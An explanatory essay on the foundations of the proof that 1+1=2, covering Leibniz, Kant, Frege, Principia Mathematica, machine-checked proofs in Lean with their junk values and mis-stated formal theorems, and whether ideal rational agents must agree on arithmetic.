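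Frege otherwise admired the proof. Given the associative law, a similar proof works for every sum of particular numbers. Frege could think of no better way for a number like 437,986 to be "given to us" than by defining it from the number before it.

Nutting doubts that such definitions can be the source of our knowledge of arithmetic. If "4 is 3 and 1" defines the number four, it only identifies an object with itself, which is no use in a proof. If it defines the numeral "4", as Leibniz seems to have intended, the definition works only if "3+1" already refers to a number, so we must already understand the plus sign. Nutting concludes that these proofs make our knowledge more secure, but that we can follow them only because we already grasp how the numbers are arranged. That seems right about how people learn arithmetic, but the proof is still valid. A proof can show that a conclusion follows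 even if nobody first came to believe it that way.

### Kant and Frege on 7+5=12

Between Leibniz and Frege, Immanuel Kant argued that definitions and logic are not enough to establish such sums. He called a judgement analytic if its predicate is already contained in the concept of its subject, as in "all bodies are extended", and synthetic if it adds something. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he classed 7+5=12 as synthetic. In his view, the concept of the sum of seven and five contains the thought of uniting the two numbers, but not of which number results. To reach twelve we need what he called intuition, such as counting on from seven with five fingers. Kant still held that we know the result independently of experience.

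Kant thought larger numbers made the point even clearer, since we will not find the sum in the concepts however long we analyse them. Frege drew the opposite conclusion, because nobody has an intuition of 654,768 things, yet we can easily work out that 654,768+436,382=1,091,150. If sums had no proofs, there would also be infinitely many basic truths of arithmetic, one for each sum. Frege agreed with the mathematician Hermann Hankel that this was paradoxical. It is more plausible that all the sums follow from a few general laws.

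A Kantian could reply that long addition relies on intuition too, because we look at the columns of digits and carry from one to the next. Frege would have to answer that the columns are only an aid, and that we could replace every step with an explicit inference.

Kant and Frege also used "analytic" differently. Frege counted a truth as analytic if it can be proved from definitions and the general laws of logic. So 7 + 5 = 12 could be analytic in Frege's sense even if Kant was right that we don't think of twelve when we think of seven plus five. Their real disagreement was over whether the proof needs anything besides logic and definitions.

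Heck quotes a letter in which Frege said he had nearly completed a book showing that "the first principles of computation" follow from definitions by logical laws alone. Frege also defined the numbers themselves in logical terms. He defined zero as the number of things that are not identical with themselves, and one as the number of things identical with zero.

When Frege turned the plan into a fully formal system, one of his axioms, Basic Law V, led to a contradiction. The axiom implies that every concept has an extension, roughly the class of things that fall under it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. As Heck notes, this makes the system inconsistent. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so both "1+1=2" and "1+1=3" could be derived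 in Frege's system, and deriving a statement there did not show that it was true.

### The full derivation

The standard modern derivation is less ambitious. It doesn't try to get the numbers out of logic, but takes zero and the successor operation S as given and adds two axioms for addition:

x + 0 = x

x + Sy = S(x + y)

In words, adding zero changes nothing, and adding the successor of n gives the successor of the result of adding n. As before, "1" is short for S0 and "2" for SS0. The derivation then takes five lines.

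| Line | Equation | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) | The axiom x+Sy=S(x+y), with S0 for x and 0 for y |
| 2 | S0 + 0 = S0 | The axiom x+0=x, with S0 for x |
| 3 | S(S0 + 0) = SS0 | Line 2 and a rule for equality: equals have equal successors |
| 4 | S0 + S0 = SS0 | Lines 1 and 3 and a rule for equality: if a=b and b=c, then a=c |
| 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Line 4 and the definitions of "1" and "2" |

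Lines 1 and 2 also rely on the logical rule that lets us substitute particular terms for the variables in a general law. The derivation uses nothing else, so it requires no counting.

Leibniz's regrouping problem seems to have vanished, but it has only moved into the axioms. If we write y+1 for Sy, the axiom x+Sy=S(x+y) becomes x+(y+1)=(x+y)+1. With 2 for x and 1 for y, this is 2+(1+1)=(2+1)+1, exactly the step that Leibniz left out. (The full associative law then follows by mathematical induction.)

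Hermann Grassmann used this equation to define addition in 1861, and Frege objected that the definition was circular because the plus sign appears on both sides. The circularity is harmless if we also have x+0=x. Each use of the equation reduces the number being added by one, so after finitely many uses we reach zero, where x+0=x gives the answer. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that exactly one operation on the natural numbers satisfies both equations. This justifies calling them a definition of addition, but whether a definition can make anything true is a separate question.

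Leibniz defines "2" as 1+1, so for him 1+1=2 is a definition. Here it is a theorem, because "2" is defined as the successor of 1. With either definition, we have to prove that 1+1 is the successor of 1. Leibniz's definition makes 1+1=2 immediate, but we still need that proof to show that 2 is the next number after 1.

The derivation doesn't assume that different numerals stand for different numbers, so 1+1=2 is also true in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 and 0 are the same. To rule out 1+1=3, we need two more axioms, that zero is not the successor of anything and that different numbers have different successors. Suppose that 1+1 were 3. Since it is also 2, we would have SS0=SSS0. By the second axiom, we can remove one S from each side to get S0=SS0, and then another to get 0=S0. But that would make zero a successor, which the first axiom rules out. So someone who accepts only the addition axioms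 and the rules for equality is committed to 1+1=2, but not to denying 1+1=3.

### Principia Mathematica

Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell took a much longer route in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), which famously takes hundreds of pages to reach 1+1=2. The relevant theorem, 54.43, is on page 379 of the first edition of volume one.

The length comes mostly from the groundwork in logic. Whitehead and Russell wanted to derive arithmetic from logic, as Frege had attempted, but without the contradiction in his system, so they could not take any numbers as given. They began with laws for "or" and "not", went on to "all" and "some", and then developed general theories of identity, classes and relations. They also arranged everything in a hierarchy of types, which prevents a class from being a member of itself and so blocks Russell's paradox. After this, they defined 1 as the class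 of all classes with one member and 2 as the class of all classes with two members. Much of the material before theorem 54.43 is for other theorems, so the proof of this one requires far less than all the pages before it.

The theorem is about classes α and β that each have exactly one member. They have no member in common if and only if their union has exactly two members.

In outline, let x be the only member of α and y the only member of β. The combined class then contains only x and y. By definition, it has two members exactly when x and y are different, which is the case exactly when α and β don't overlap.

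This condition rules out the case of the lame sheep by the gate, which belonged to both groups. But the theorem is not quite "1+1=2", since it contains no plus sign. Whitehead and Russell defined addition of numbers only in the second volume. Their definition first replaces overlapping classes with separate copies, so the equation, which they drily called "occasionally useful", follows without any condition.

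The five-line derivation doesn't show how numbers apply to things. Theorem 54.43 takes many more pages to prove, but it is about classes of any objects whatever, so it applies directly to one sheep in the barn and another in the field. It also requires many more assumptions. For their general theory of numbers, Whitehead and Russell even needed to assume that there are infinitely many objects, which doesn't look like a law of logic. That weakens the case for Frege's claim that arithmetic needs only logic.

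People were already sure that 1+1=2 before Principia Mathematica appeared in 1910. In its preface, Whitehead and Russell wrote that the main reason to accept a theory of this sort is that ordinary mathematics follows from it. If their axioms had implied that 1+1=3, they would have given up the axioms.

### Checking the proof by computer

A computer can check the derivation. People write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. Lean is a widely used proof assistant with a large shared library of mathematics called Mathlib.

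Lean's definition of addition on the natural numbers consists of the two equations x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y). The proof of 1+1=2 can be the single word "rfl", short for "reflexivity", the principle that everything equals itself. This works because Lean may compute before it compares. Using the equations as instructions for rewriting, it turns 1+1 into S(1+0) and then into S1, which is 2. Both sides are now the same, so reflexivity applies. The lines of the table haven't disappeared, but the user no longer has to write them out. (For speed, Lean adds large numerals with a built-in arithmetic routine, which is one more piece of software to trust.)

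According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system constructs explicit proofs and passes them to a small trusted kernel, which does the final checking. The rest of the system can be complicated and even faulty, because the kernel will reject a bad proof wherever it came from. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to John McCarthy, who proposed in 1962 that a single program could check every step of a proof written precisely enough. People then need to examine only that program, instead of a new one for each theorem.

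Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, recommends reading a proof checker to decide whether to trust it. A checker that only verifies explicit steps can be shorter than almost any serious formal proof, so people can understand it and then rely on it for proofs too long to read. They can also run the proof through a different checker or on different hardware. In 1979 three computer scientists had argued that people can only believe machine-checked proofs blindly or not at all. Pollack replies that independent checking lets the mathematical community test them gradually, as it does ordinary proofs. Unlike belief in an ordinary proof, though, belief in a machine-checked one depends partly on empirical knowledge about physical machines. This hardly matters for 1+1=2, because anyone can check the five lines by hand.

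### What theorem is it?

Pollack separates two questions about a machine-checked proof, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can check whether a derivation is correct in a given formal system. Whether the derived formula means what people claim is an informal question, and Pollack thinks readers have to answer it with their own understanding. To do this, they need to read only the formal statement, any unproved assumptions the proof uses, and the definitions the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions, not the whole proof.

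For "1+1=2", these definitions include the plus sign and the numerals. In Lean every numeral has a type, such as natural number or rational number, and the type can change the answer. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, gives the example 1/2×2. The result is 1 if the numerals are rational numbers. If they are natural numbers, division discards the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 and the result is 0. Lean can infer the type from both sides of an equation, so someone asked to fill in the right-hand side could correctly answer either 0 or 1, depending on the type they chose. Specifying the type before asking avoids this ambiguity.

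Subtraction has a similar trap. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, because there are no negative natural numbers. So 1−2 is 0, and 1−2+2 is 2 instead of 1.

Division by zero is the most notorious case. In Mathlib, 1/0=0. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib's division function needs a value for 1/0. Clason and colleagues note that people call such arbitrary outputs "junk values".

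Setting 1/0=0 does not create a contradiction in Mathlib. Multiplying both sides by 0 to conclude that 1=0 would require the law (a/b)×b=a, which Mathlib states only for nonzero b. Mathlib's "/" agrees with ordinary division except when the divisor is zero, where ordinary division has no value. So "1/0=0" is true as Mathlib defines "/", and it does not conflict with ordinary arithmetic.

The convention saves work. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the record of the Lean community's online forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the standard example, (a+b)/c=a/c+b/c. Nobody has to check that c isn't zero before using this law, because both sides are zero when c is zero.

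According to *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025), earlier versions of Lean instead required a proof for each division that the denominator was not zero, which made expressions awkward to rewrite. In *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, Paulson (2021) considers logics that allow terms without a value, and logics with a third truth value for "undefined". Paulson sees drawbacks in both, and objects that a third truth value would force mathematicians to give up classical logic. A participant in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025) described restricting the domain of such functions as possible in theory, but "annoying in practice".

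Junk values don't make a proof invalid, because the kernel checks every step using the definitions as they are. They matter only when they affect the statement being proved. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement requires only addition, powers and "not equal". A proof could divide by zero repeatedly and still prove the theorem. The same is true of 1+1=2, since adding natural numbers always gives a proper value.

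Clason and colleagues found a case in their own library where a junk value did affect the statement. In the intended lemma, U and V are subspaces of a space with a notion of perpendicularity. If U has finite dimension and V has a larger dimension, then V contains a non-zero vector perpendicular to everything in U. An AI agent formalised "dimension" with a Mathlib function that takes only natural-number values and returns 0 for an infinite-dimensional space. The condition that U has a smaller dimension than V was therefore impossible to satisfy when V was infinite-dimensional. The formal lemma was true and its proof correct, but it covered only finite-dimensional V. Clason and colleagues replaced the function with one that measures infinite dimensions properly.

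### Displays that mislead

Reading the formal statement is harder than it sounds because, as Pollack points out, the reader sees a string on a screen, while the checker operates on an internal structure that records how the parts of the formula fit together. One program translates the string into the structure, and another translates it back. If we don't understand these translations, we won't know which theorem we have, even if the kernel is perfectly reliable. Pollack therefore wants every proof assistant to have an official notation that is simple to translate in both directions, even if users prefer something more convenient for everyday work.

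Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, named the problem after Pollack. A system should never prove a falsehood, and it should also never lead users to think it has proved one. Wiedijk proposed testing for this by checking whether a system can correctly read back the formulas it has printed, and found that many systems failed.

An exchange between Schmalz and other users of the proof assistant Isabelle lists common causes, such as displays that omit types or show different operations with the same symbol. A system that hides the types of numerals could display "1+1=0" for a theorem about arithmetic modulo 2, and a reader might take it for a claim about ordinary numbers. A user could also introduce the plus sign as notation for "the larger of", and the system would then correctly certify "1+1=1". Both proofs would be valid, but a reader who assumed the usual meanings would misinterpret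 the strings.

### Correct proofs of unintended statements

Two questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős show how a formal statement can differ from the intended one, even when the proof is correct.

Erdős problem 124 starts with a set of different bases, all whole numbers of at least 3. Subtracting one from each base and adding the reciprocals of the results must give at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, because 1/2+1/3+1/6=1. Each base has a list of the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in that base. The list for base 3 starts 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, and the list for base 4 starts 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of one number from each list.

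In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to prove in Lean that the answer to one version of Erdős problem 124 is yes. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean forum whether this was a big deal. Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem had to confirm first that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, confirmed it but noted that Erdős had published two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved an easy version from 1997, and its proof seemed to give no information about the harder version in the original 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder question in 1997 too and written it down wrongly.

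Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions separately. The harder one excludes the lowest powers of each base, so 1, for instance, is removed from every list. *Formal Conjectures* reports another flaw in the formal statement, which initially included an unintended hypothesis. Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis, so the result held without it.

So the proof answered a question that Erdős had asked in print, though perhaps not the one he had in mind. No proof checker could have detected this, because the evidence consists of two old publications and guesses about what their author was thinking.

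Erdős problem 728 was defective as published. It asks whether a!×b! can divide n!×(a+b−n)! when a+b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n and neither a nor b is too small compared with n. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The question has a trivial answer for suitable choices of "too small". If a and b both equal n, then both products are n!×n!, and a+b is 2n, which is far beyond the required size once n is large. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the corrected version adds an upper limit, so that a+b can exceed n only by an amount comparable to log n. This excludes the trivial solutions. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a write-up of a Lean proof by Aristotle that settled the problem.

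Such mismatches are more common when a program writes the formal statement as well as the proof. In *From 67% to 97%*, Rivin (2026) gave the program Aristotle 823 problems from a classic textbook by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Lean accepted a proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements correctly expressed the problem. The number of accepted proofs therefore greatly overstates how many problems Aristotle solved.

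Human review reduces the errors but does not eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, and contributors have corrected 291 mistakes of this kind. Nearly half misrepresented the informal text, for example by leaving out a condition, and about a third came from overlooking how Lean treats types or operations. An audit of a fixed sample of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones, only three of which were weaker than intended.

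The danger is smaller for simple arithmetic. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, considers the risk relatively low for such conjectures because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations. A reader has to check long chains of definitions in advanced subjects, but only a few definitions for 1+1=2 in the natural numbers.

Pollack's claim that machines can't do this comparison looks less secure than it did in 1997, since AI agents now compare formal statements with informal ones. In the library of Clason and colleagues, one model flagged 17 of 224 items as mismatches. After they reorganised the library, three rounds of review by a newer model found one mismatch in total. They still want human reviewers to confirm that the statements are right. Pollack also imagined a distant future in which mathematicians state everything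 formally from the start, so nobody would need to compare new statements with informal ones. Even then, somebody would have had to judge that x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y) match what people mean by adding.

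## Whether every ideal rational agent would agree

Anyone can check the five-line derivation of 1+1=2, and it seems that anyone who checked it carefully would accept it. This suggests an argument that the sentence is objective. The argument is about ideal rational agents, imagined reasoners who make no slips and have no limits of time or memory:

1. The agents share the definitions of "1", "2" and "+".
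2. They share the rules of inference.
3. They make no slips and never run out of time or memory.
4. Therefore, they all reach the conclusion that 1+1=2.
5. Therefore, it is objective that 1+1=2.

The axioms x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y) define "+" here. One can doubt whether two agents ever really share a definition, but that doubt is about what determines meaning, so we can assume for now that they do.

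People often shorten this claim to say that any rational being with the same definitions would get the same answer. That leaves out the shared rules, which cause much of the trouble.

### Getting to the same conclusion

Even given all three premises, the agents might not reach 1+1=2. Rules of inference permit steps but don't determine which ones to take. An agent could derive 0+0=0, 1+0=1, 2+0=2 and so on forever, without making a mistake or ever reaching 1+1.

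So we have to add that the agents look for an answer. With unlimited time, they can do this mechanically, by listing all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a derivation of 1+1=2. A derivation is a finite string, so if one exists, they will find it. (For a sentence that the axioms leave undecided, the search would never end.)

In an online debate about convergence, one participant objected that real reasoners are nothing like ideal ones. The participant gave a 56-digit number and said that each of its prime factors has 6 as its second digit. A short proof can simply list the factors, but someone given only the number has to search for them. With larger numbers the search becomes hopeless, and much of cryptography depends on this. So one reasoner can have a proof that another, with the same axioms and rules, will in practice never find. This matters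 for mathematics in general, but hardly for 1+1=2, which can be derived in five lines.

The agents also have to accept the axioms and keep accepting them. Deriving a sentence isn't the same as believing it, since a reasoner who derives something absurd may drop an axiom instead. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman emphasised this difference. Logic determines what follows from our beliefs, but not whether we should accept a consequence we dislike or revise the beliefs.

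### The Tortoise and Achilles

Lewis Carroll, who wrote the *Alice* books and taught mathematics at Oxford, showed in 1895 why shared rules need a premise of their own. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks Achilles to consider three sentences from a proof by Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
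- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to accept a further sentence, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, but that is another conditional, so he has to write it down as D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well, and then asks for E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

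Achilles can't win this way. At each stage, he adds "if everything on the list is true, Z is true" to the list of sentences that the Tortoise accepts. But the new sentence only connects the old list with Z, so there is still no sentence that connects the longer list with Z.

The Tortoise could stop the derivation of 1+1=2 in the same way. The fourth line, S0+S0=SS0, follows from S0+S0=S(S0+0) and S(S0+0)=SS0 by the rule that if a=b and b=c, then a=c. This rule is nearly the same as Carroll's A. Someone could accept both equations, and accept the rule as a true statement about equality, without ever inferring the fourth line.

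Nobody replied to the dialogue in print during Carroll's lifetime. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing a volume of articles about the dialogue, write that it still has no accepted resolution after more than 120 years, and that many scholars doubt whether Carroll had a specific purpose. One contributor, John Woods, takes back two claims he made in a 1965 article and now sees the dialogue as anticipating Harman.

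In a well-known reading, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that knowing a rule of inference means knowing how to do something, and that no extra information can replace this. That seems right for the ideal agents. A computer file could contain all the axioms and an exact statement of every rule, but no theorems would appear until a program applied the rules. Likewise, giving an agent more definitions or true sentences doesn't guarantee that it will draw any conclusions from them.

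The Tortoise never gives a reason to think that Z might be false. Yudkowsky's *Proofs, Implications, and Models* explains what makes a step valid with an example about kittens. Suppose that all kittens are little and that everything little is innocent. We can imagine worlds with guilty kittens, but in any such world there is either a kitten that isn't little or a little thing that isn't innocent. So the step to "all kittens are innocent" never leads from truths to a falsehood, and a listener who declines to take it doesn't change that. (We used logic to rule out the guilty kitten, of course, and the Tortoise could decline that too.)

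### Minds that reject the argument

Carroll's Tortoise is a joke, but Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that such a mind could exist. On his view, for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind does not accept it.

Part of the case against universal agreement rests on the number of possible minds. About two to the power of a trillion minds can be specified in a trillion bits, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This doesn't prove much on its own, because some claims are true of all these minds by definition. For example, every one of them can be specified in a trillion bits, and that claim is no more likely to be false when there are more minds.

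Yudkowsky's physical argument is more convincing. Suppose that when some mind accepts an argument, a transistor in it outputs +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, and at that moment a little grey man could climb out and set the output to −3 volts. Nothing in the laws of physics prevents this. Anyone who thinks the argument must persuade every mind would have to believe that some other force appears from nowhere and stops the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is a property of the minds that process an argument, not of the argument.

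Yudkowsky thinks people resist this because they imagine a ghost inside every mind, a core of reasonableness that can review the rest of the mind and overrule it. He thinks stripping away all of a mind's assumptions would leave a rock, not the perfectly open-minded philosopher these people expect to be able to persuade.

In 2013, another writer on the same website extended the point to mathematics and science, after a reader assumed that those subjects, at least, have universally compelling arguments. The writer's mathematical example was modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A. Carroll's story shows what rejecting an instance of this rule would be like.

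The examples from science are stranger. A mind could expect things to become less likely the more often they happen. If we pointed out that this method has always failed, the mind could reply that this is why it should work next time. Another mind draws from an urn of ten balls, convinced that each ball had a one-in-four chance of being red, independently of the others. After drawing three red balls, it still gives the next one a one-in-four chance. Its calculation is correct, but because it assumes the balls are independent, it can never learn anything about the remaining balls from the ones it has drawn.

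The writer didn't find such minds troubling. Even if no evidence could persuade some creationist that the Earth is old, the Earth's age would still be an objective fact. Similarly, a mind that rejects the derivation of 1+1=2 doesn't make the sum a matter of opinion. The possibility of such minds counts against the ideal-agent argument but not against its conclusion, because nothing would be objective if objectivity required every possible mind to agree.

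Readers of the post soon suggested the natural response, which is to leave out the odd minds. One reader noted that a "universally compelling" argument could be one that compels everything, including rocks and minds without modus ponens, or one that compels every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. People who think mathematics has universally compelling arguments presumably mean the second sense.

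Somebody else asked what "sane" means here. If it means using modus ponens and a few similar rules, then the definition just excludes everyone who would disagree. We could show in the same way that all sane minds like ice cream, by counting only minds that like it as sane.

Another reader proposed a better definition, on which a mind is sane if it tends strongly enough to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. This definition doesn't mention modus ponens. We expect sane minds to use modus ponens because we believe it leads from truths to truths, and that a mind that went against it would often reach false conclusions. If there could be a world in which modus ponens failed, a sane mind in that world would not use it.

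This avoids the ice-cream problem, because liking ice cream has nothing to do with drawing true conclusions. But it uses truth to explain what a sane mind is, so anyone who tries to prove that there are truths about sums from agreement among rational minds alone has assumed the conclusion. Someone who already thinks there are such truths can still accept this account and explain why sane minds agree about them.

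Another proposal used survival as the test. A mind that doesn't want to die, believes that drinking some poison would kill it, and concludes that it should drink the poison will soon die. Perhaps, then, some arguments are compelling to every mind that can function in a moderately complicated environment. Others replied that ignoring a good argument is sometimes useful, for example to a person whose job depends on not understanding it, and that a mind could reject modus ponens in some situations and use it in the rest. A creature that got 1+1 wrong would probably suffer for it fairly often, but one with a fixed false belief about the sum of two enormous numbers could live a long and happy life.

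### Whether understanding forces agreement

If a grey man under a mind's transistor makes it output −3 volts, the mind may not have rejected the argument. The output could just be a malfunction, like the one neutrinos cause in Yudkowsky's other thought experiment. A mind has to understand an argument to reject it, and perhaps no mind that understood the derivation of 1+1=2 could reject it.

Many philosophers have thought that understanding a word requires accepting certain simple truths or inferences that involve it. On this view, someone who won't infer B from "if A then B" and A doesn't mean what we mean by "if", and someone who denies that x+0=x isn't talking about addition. The American philosopher W. V. Quine wrote of a logician who rejects a basic law, "when he tries to deny the doctrine he only changes the subject".

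This would greatly help the ideal-agent argument, because agents who shared the definitions and understood words like "if" and "every" would automatically share the basic rules. The premise about rules would then need no separate defence.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against the view in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). Rattan and Wikforss (2017), in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, describe his target as the claim that, necessarily, one understands if and only if one assents to the relevant truth. As a counterexample, Williamson imagined two native speakers of English, Peter and Stephen, who understand the elementary logical truth "Every vixen is a vixen" perfectly well and still reject it.

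Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F. Most modern logicians disagree, but plenty of earlier ones thought the same. Peter also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes do not exist. If there are no foxes, there are no vixens, so Peter concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

Stephen thinks that a sentence applying a vague word to a borderline case is neither true nor false. Some distant ancestor of today's foxes was a borderline vixen. For that animal, neither half of "If it is a vixen, it is a vixen" has a truth value, and in Stephen's logic the whole sentence has none either. So Stephen doesn't accept "Every vixen is a vixen", which would be true only if the conditional were true of every animal.

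Both may be wrong, but it is hard to believe that they don't understand the sentence. They use "every" and "vixen" in conversation like anyone else, so a dictionary would not help them, and they can explain their reasons to people who disagree.

There is a real case as well. In 1985 the American logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens. Before the US presidential election of 1980, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. A person who followed the news could believe both of these:

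- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But the person had no reason to believe this, because if Reagan lost, the winner would almost certainly be Carter. Many philosophers think something else has gone wrong in the example, but it would be absurd to suggest that McGee needs to learn what "if" means.

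Defenders of the link might weaken it by saying that understanding a sentence only requires a disposition to accept it, and that Peter and Stephen still have this disposition, although their theories override it. Williamson rejects this version too, since people can get so used to a theory that even their first reaction changes. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, thinks Williamson is right to question the strict theses, but notes that he wants to reject more than those. A person may have to accept most of the simple truths about foxes, or most simple inferences with "if", without having to accept any particular one.

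The weaker view is plausible, and it would rule out a Tortoise who never inferred anything. But it isn't enough for the ideal-agent argument, which depends on the agents agreeing about particular steps.

Deriving 1+1=2 requires very little logic beyond substitution and two rules for equality. The derivation contains no vague words, which are what worry Stephen, and needs no conditionals inside conditionals, which are what worry McGee. Intuitionists reject the law that either a statement or its negation always holds, but no line of the derivation relies on that law. So agents who disagreed about a good deal of logic could still agree about this sum, and the premise about shared rules can be much weaker than it looks. Agreement about more advanced mathematics would require more shared logic.

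Peter's kind of dissent is harder to avoid. Some philosophers think that numbers don't exist and that "1+1=2", taken literally, requires them to exist. They therefore decline to call it true, although they know the definitions and can follow the derivation as well as anyone. They do accept that it follows from the axioms.

### What counts as ideal

The premise that the agents make no slips may assume more than it appears to, depending on what counts as a slip. Miscopying a symbol clearly counts. If having the wrong theory of logic also counts, then ideal agents have the right theory by definition, and it is no surprise that they agree.

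Philosophers who study rational belief have thought about such agents for other reasons. Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* lists some of the norms they discuss, including logical omniscience, infinitely precise degrees of confidence, and instant revision of beliefs when new evidence comes in. Not all of them accept every norm, but they don't reject any for being too difficult for humans.

Carr distinguishes two senses of "ideal". An ideal can be a simplification, such as a physicist's frictionless plane, which leaves something out so that the rest is easier to study. It can also be a standard of perfection. Ideal agents are ideal in both senses, and Carr holds that the norms they satisfy also apply to actual people, who fail to meet them.

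Carr uses an example about a library to answer the objection that we can't be obliged to do what is impossible for us. Kerry ought to return some books by six o'clock. But given that it is already 5.40 and the library is an hour away, Kerry ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true. They rank the possible outcomes in the same way and differ only in whether they treat Kerry's lateness as fixed. Similarly, people ought never to forget evidence, but given that they have forgotten some, they ought to go by what they remember. If this is right, a claim about what ideal agents would conclude also describes a standard that our own reasoning can meet or fall short of.

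Carr also gives a reason to expect ideal agents to share their rules. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every natural number is the sum of four squares. Carr describes a fictional Lagrange who infers this theorem from the axioms of arithmetic with no steps in between. The theorem follows from the axioms, so this inference can never lead from truths to a falsehood. Yet by everyday standards it is irrational, and we would call it a lucky guess.

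Following the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, Carr explains the everyday standard as partly a convention. Humans can manage only a few rules, and they have to agree on which ones if they want to trust each other's conclusions. Many small sets of rules would have worked equally well. An agent without our limits wouldn't have to choose. It could use every valid rule, including the fictional Lagrange's, so all ideal agents would have the same deductive rules.

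This works for deduction because valid rules can't conflict with each other, but standards for weighing evidence that falls short of proof can. Carr imagines one person who needs to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, to become 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, and another who needs only 19. Carr suspects, without being fully convinced, that there may be no objective way to choose between such standards. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, two reasoners draw four red balls and one white one from a barrel. Both correctly apply Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, but because they began with different assumptions about the barrel, one now gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red and the other gives it 2/7. So perfectly rational agents might disagree about what inconclusive evidence supports and still agree about arithmetic.

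This is probably the best support for the premise about shared rules, but it assumes there is a fact about which rules are valid. An intuitionist and a classical mathematician could both describe an ideal agent who uses all the valid rules and mean different agents. Also, logic alone requires only those who accept the addition axioms to accept 1+1=2, and it doesn't require anyone to accept those axioms.

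A simpler definition, on which an ideal agent believes every truth, would make agreement about 1+1=2 reveal nothing special about arithmetic, because all such agents would also agree about yesterday's weather. Carr argues that believing every truth also fails as a norm. Suppose that some sentence is true and you are uncertain about it. It is then also true that you are uncertain. If you came to believe both truths, you would no longer be uncertain, so your belief that you are uncertain would be false.

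### Why the agents agree

Suppose that the agents do all reach 1+1=2. They might agree because the sentence is true, or it might be true because they agree.

Agreement among ideal rational agents isn't enough to make a statement true. If they all adopted Frege's inconsistent system, they could derive 1+1=3 without making an error in reasoning, and so all agree on something false.

To prevent this, we could add the premises that the axioms are true and that the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. But then 1+1=2 follows from these premises without any appeal to the agents. The conclusion is true even if nobody ever carries out the derivation.

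We could also ask what would happen if the agents had agreed on something else. The narrator of *Math is Subjunctively Objective* held that 2+3 would still be 5 whatever people thought. The sceptic compares this to imagining that all motion in the universe has stopped, while picturing oneself as an observer for whom time still passes. In both cases, the sceptic suggests, we keep the thing we were trying to leave out. The narrator doubts that the analogy is very deep.

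It is hard to describe a case in which all ideal agents think that 1+1=3. If "ideal" means reliably reaching the truth, they can't all think this, but then their agreement depends on the truth, and not the other way round. If "ideal" only means following the shared rules without slips, the agents would need different axioms from ours. For example, if they had x+0=Sx in place of x+0=x, they would correctly derive 1+1=3. But the obvious interpretation of their "+" is "add the two numbers and then add one more", and on that interpretation they are right and don't disagree with us about addition.

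The online debate with the 56-digit number was mainly about what convergence shows. One participant denied that there is a realm of mathematical truths such as 2+2=4, but held that there are mind-independent facts about what follows from given axioms by given rules. The participant argued that agents with the same axioms and rules tend to arrive at the same theorems, so there must be something for them to converge on. Likewise, when different people get the same result from an experiment, we suppose that something outside them produced it. Since what the agents converge on isn't a physical object, the participant concluded that it must be a Platonic one.

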